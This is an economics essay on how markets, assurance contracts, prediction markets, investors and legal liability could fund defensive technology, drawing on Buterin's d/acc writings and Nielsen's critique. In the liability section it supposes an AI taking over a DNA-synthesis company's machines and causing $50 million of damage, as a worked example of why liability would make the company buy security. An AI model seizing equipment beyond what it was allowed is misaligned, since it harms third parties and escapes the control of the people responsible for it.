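Buyers are much worse at judging protection against rare events. A shelter for a pandemic that comes once in fifty years may fail the first time its owner needs it, long after the builder has retired. Until then, a useless shelter and a good one give the owner the same result, so a builder who misjudges what people need can do well for decades. Independent inspectors could test the shelter sooner, but the buyer would then be relying on their judgement.

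A defence that everybody wants can still leave people with fewer choices. *My techno-optimism* observes that the fight against spam has left email in the hands of a few providers and made it very hard to start a new one. Most users wanted the filters, but they never agreed to that result. Nielsen thinks most people cannot really leave Apple, Google and Microsoft, yet he is puzzled that these companies don't behave much worse, given how much they know about their users. Competition may restrain them more than the difficulty of leaving suggests, or they may fear regulators.

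### One shelter or a thousand people's air

Suppose a town has one crew that can install air equipment this month. A rich resident offers $10,000 for a private shelter. A thousand other residents would each pay $5 to clean the air in the halls and stations they share. The table compares what happens under different rules.

| Rule | Shelter | Shared air |
|---|---|---|
| Highest payment, if everyone pays | $10,000 | $5,000 |
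| Highest payment, if four in five residents leave it to the others | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| One vote each | 1 vote | 1,000 votes |
| Quadratic funding under the full formula | $10,000 | $5 million |

The crew builds the shelter if it chooses by the money offered, and cleans the air under either of the other rules. Purchasing power decides the first row. If the rich resident has $10 million, the bid is a thousandth of their wealth, while a neighbour who can spare $500 offers a hundredth of theirs. The neighbour sacrifices more, but the crew compares only the dollar amounts. The residents also lose in the second row, because each can breathe the cleaner air without paying for it.

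A defender of markets would say that the town won't have to choose between the two projects for long. If cleaning the air costs $4,000 and everyone pays, for a total of $5,000, a second crew can do the work and keep $1,000. This is a good argument in ordinary times, when more crews and filters can arrive. It is weaker in the first weeks of a pandemic, or when both projects need the same few specialists, because the rich resident's bid then takes workers or supplies away from the other residents.

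Economists have also worked on the problem of residents who don't pay. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, showed how a business could profitably supply some public goods. In a simple version, an entrepreneur asks each of the thousand residents to promise $4.50, on condition that all of them sign. If they do, the entrepreneur collects $4,500, spends $4,000 on the equipment and keeps $500. If anyone refuses, nobody pays, and the entrepreneur gives $1 to everyone who signed.

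Suppose a resident, Maya, values the cleaner air at $5. If everybody else signs, her signature completes the deal and leaves her 50 cents better off, while refusing leaves her with nothing. If somebody else refuses, signing earns her $1. She does better by signing whatever the others do. If one resident forgets to sign, though, the entrepreneur loses $999. A lower threshold would reduce that risk but tempt people not to sign in the hope that enough others will. The contract could work for a block of flats, but it would be much harder to use for everyone who might catch the next virus, and it does not address the rich resident's larger bid.

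The history of lighthouses shows that private builders can supply a public good, with some help from public authority in collecting the money. Lighthouses were once the standard example of something only a government could supply, because their builders seemed to have no way to charge passing ships. Coase (1974), in *The Lighthouse in Economics*, challenged this by describing British lighthouses that private builders ran at a profit. The Crown had given these builders the right to collect tolls, which ships paid in port, often to customs officers. *Lighthouses*, a later survey, reports that recent studies have found various mixtures of private and public finance.

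In *The political economy of d/acc*, a talk at Ethereum's Devcon conference, Dourado (2024) drew the more optimistic lesson that private groups have often supplied public goods throughout economic history, and that their methods could help reduce AI's risks without central control. An essay from AIER, a free-market research institute, adds that critics shouldn't compare real markets with an imaginary perfect government. This is fair, and a real town council might well neglect the town's air too. But even the residents who lose a council vote had one vote each, the same as the owner of the shelter.

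### How much of the benefit companies keep

Andreessen defended markets by citing Nordhaus's estimate that a technology's creators keep only a small share of its value. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* explains that the estimate covers the American economy outside farming after the Second World War. Innovators started with about 7% of the gains but kept only about 2.2% of the total as their advantage faded.

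That is a good argument for the results of innovation, but it also helps explain why companies leave valuable things unbuilt. Suppose a virus sensor would cost $50 million to develop and be worth $1 billion to the public. A company that expected to keep 2.2% of the benefit, or $22 million, would drop the project. It would go ahead only if the sensor were worth nearly $2.3 billion. Nordhaus's figure is an average across innovations that reached the market, so it doesn't measure how many good ones companies abandoned or how much the maker of a particular sensor would keep. An open design would probably lower the maker's share further, because competitors could copy it at once.

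Nielsen applies the same reasoning to Covid. He says the vaccine makers captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Larger rewards would presumably draw more companies into preparing for the next pandemic. He gives no calculation, and whether he is right depends largely on where the extra money would come from. Higher prices might have left poorer countries with fewer doses. Governments could instead promise a large prize for a vaccine that works, but officials would then decide which diseases to offer prizes for.

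### The market change that Buterin left out

Buterin doubts that the pursuit of profit will lead to the right technologies, so he has never relied on markets alone. In *My techno-optimism*, he tells developers to build profitable things but to be much more selective about which ones. He also tells libertarians that d/acc allows government intervention now, at least if cultural persuasion fails, to prevent a much greater loss of freedom later.

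Nielsen agrees that profit is a poor guide, but complains that Buterin never specifies how the market should change. Safety and security are often public goods, so somebody has to make them more profitable, as a price on carbon does for clean energy. In a footnote, Nielsen suggests that taxing AI for the harm it does might fund a basic income. Without such a change, d/acc relies on developers acting on their values where the returns are poor, and he doubts that will be enough.

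Buterin told 80,000 Hours that others had raised the same objection, asking what "should" means in his essay when capitalists want money and governments want to save it and win the next election. His example of clean indoor air supports the objection. He said that every expert agrees it matters. Many such measures, he said, would need no coercion and perhaps $5 billion of public money at most, yet nobody was making them happen everywhere.

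In *d/acc*, written a year after his first essay, Buterin partly answers Nielsen. One answer is funding mechanisms such as quadratic and deep funding. He hopes they will eventually fund public goods about as accurately and fairly as markets fund private ones, though he admits that markets do this far from perfectly. The other is liability, which changes the market directly by making some people pay for harm.

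### Investors choose before customers do

Many founders who want to build defensive technology need investors, so investors help decide which products get built before customers can refuse them. In Entrepreneur First's def/acc programme, according to 80,000 Hours, the firm paid founders' living costs for 12 weeks while they looked for partners and ideas, and received in return an option to invest $250,000 in each company. It then spent another 12 weeks preparing the founders to raise money from other investors.

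Customers can still ruin a company that investors like, but they can only choose among products that got funded. Suppose a $100 million venture fund expects most of its companies to fail and hopes that one success will repay the whole fund. If it owns 10% of that company, the company has to become worth $1 billion. A business selling sewage tests to a few hundred health departments might never be worth that much, so the fund would reject it even if it could earn a steady profit and please every customer.

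Investors also learn to use whatever label attracts attention. Buterin said that when he recommends something on his blog, people in Ethereum often respond with about 10% changed behaviour and 90% new descriptions of what they were already doing. He thought a good slogan needed "teeth", applied by people who care more about its goals than about profiting from existing work. He didn't say who these people would be, but investors are poorly suited to the role because they have clients to repay.

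Vitalik Buterin's view of investors varies with what he wants from them. In *My techno-optimism*, he argues that a security-focused open-source movement should take a leading role in brain-computer interfaces, ahead of companies and venture funds, because the devices could read from and write to people's minds. In an interview, he speculated that billions of dollars of venture money in the field might be politically useful because it would create a large group of people with a financial reason to argue that AI should merge with humans rather than develop separately. He may be right, which would mean that an investment can shape the public debate through which people are supposed to judge it, long before most of them have seen the product.

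Investors have an advantage over donors because they lose money if nobody buys, which gives them a reason to find out what customers want. They have much less reason to ask people who use what someone else bought, such as a cleaner who works under a lamp that her employer bought.

### Bets about what a technology will do

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 60 cents suggests traders think the chance is about 60%. *d/acc* describes an imagined pandemic in 2042 in which traders on such a market put the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60%, so readers can tell that this outbreak is more serious than the usual false alarms.

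Buterin likes prediction markets partly because they are fast. He also admires Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to one another's posts, but he acknowledges complaints that some corrections during the war in Gaza took a day to appear, after people had made up their minds. He suggests giving more weight to users whose early votes match the later consensus. In *My techno-optimism*, he concedes that prediction markets are often flawed and that hardly anyone trades except on the most prominent questions. He proposes that AIs could do the trading, which might help with obscure questions, such as how much ozone a certain lamp produces, provided somebody eventually measures the answer and settles the bets.

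The economist Robin Hanson wants to use markets in decisions as well as forecasts. In *Public epistemics and futarchy*, a talk at the same conference as Dourado's, Hanson (2024) argued that betting markets could give neutral estimates on many more disputed topics and that "decision markets" could support neutral governance. For example, a town considering lamps for its schools could open one market on next winter's infection rate if it installs them and another on the rate if it doesn't. Once the town decides, it cancels the bets on the option it rejected. If the prices imply infection rates of 8% with lamps and 10% without, traders seem to expect the lamps to help.

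The comparison can mislead if traders believe the town will install lamps only when a bad flu season is coming, because the price for "with lamps" will then reflect the bad season. It might imply 12% even though the lamps would reduce infections. Choosing the schools at random would remove this distortion. A lamp company could also trade to move the price in its favour. Other traders could profit by correcting it, but in a thin market they may not bother.

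Even if traders estimated infections perfectly, the town would still have to decide whether two percentage points are worth the cost and whether parents should have a veto. Somebody also chose to measure infections rather than, say, days of school missed. In Hanson's own scheme, elected representatives would define the goals, and markets would be used only to predict which policy serves them. A prediction market can therefore improve a legitimate decision, but traders have no more right than donors to make that decision.

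Hanson and Dourado spoke on 14 November 2024, at a day of talks on d/acc. Devcon (2024) introduced Dourado as chief economist of the Abundance Institute. The day ended with the *d/acc closing panel* (2024), a half-hour discussion among Buterin, one of the inventors of quadratic funding; Hanson, an advocate of betting markets; and Dourado, an advocate of private provision.

### Making people pay for harm

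In *d/acc*, Buterin considers who should be legally liable when AI causes harm. He would start with users, because they decide how to use the system. That would encourage companies to build tools that closely follow users' intentions, since customers would not want to be liable for actions they never asked for. Some users are too poor to pay for a catastrophe, and others are anonymous, so he would also consider the companies that offer AI as a service and those that develop it.

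His most original suggestion is to hold people responsible for equipment that an AI hijacks. Suppose a company that makes DNA to order faces a 1% chance each year that an AI will take over its machines and do $50 million of damage to other people. Better security would cost $200,000 a year and halve the chance. If the company had to pay for the damage, the security would save it $250,000 a year on average, so the company would buy it. Without liability, if it stood to lose only $1 million of its own equipment, the security would save it $5,000 a year on average, and it wouldn't. Liability would create a paying customer for a defensive product without any donor choosing it, which is close to what Nielsen asked for.

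The incentive fails if the company can't pay. With $10 million in assets, it can't lose more than $10 million, so the same security would save it at most $50,000 a year. Compulsory insurance might fix this, because an insurer could charge insecure companies more. But no insurer could cover a disaster that killed most of its customers. Buterin himself points out that liability also doesn't restrain armies or others who are effectively above the law.

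All of these rules need a legislature to decide what counts as damage, who must prove it, and how much a court may award. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 shows how hard that is. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for safety and to pay for some harms if they took too little care. Buterin thought the bill, with its $100 million threshold, relied too much on the cost of training a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a highly capable model for about $6 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and Californians could hold him to account for that decision.

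Courts also give injured people a way to hold someone accountable, which d/acc's funders do not. If a classroom lamp injures a child's eyes, the parents can sue the school or manufacturer, even if nobody consulted them beforehand. But they have to wait for the injury, prove what caused it, and find a defendant their own courts can reach. If a donor paid for the research years earlier and a foreign factory copied the open design, they may find it hard to sue anyone except the school.

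Buterin's reasoning leaves a further gap for open publication. He describes liability as a kind of tax on control. People may build things they don't control, but if they keep control, the law can make them use some of it for the public's purposes. He was writing about AI, where he expects the most powerful models to be closed anyway. In biology, the same principle would exempt a laboratory that published a dangerous method for altering viruses, because it gave up control by publishing. To deter such a release, a legislature would have to make publishers responsible for what strangers do with their work, and that could also frighten people who publish harmless vaccine recipes. Buterin also warns against spreading liability everywhere, since the fear of lawsuits would hurt small inventors most.

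### What a sale can settle

Many of the customers for defensive technology will be public bodies. When a school district buys lamps, the pupils under them have not consented, but the district can act for them because voters can replace the board that signed the contract. Most of the legitimacy of such purchases comes from these elections, even though a manufacturer with a hundred such contracts can truthfully say that a hundred districts wanted its lamps.

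Private buyers can decide more about which technologies to build when they are the ones who live with the result. A free and informed purchase is probably all the permission needed for a program that warns its owner about scams, or a mask that its owner can take off. Once the public has decided that it wants cleaner air in a station, competition can help find a good supplier at a fair price. The sale of a dangerous virus method needs far more than a willing buyer, because the people most at risk are not part of the sale.
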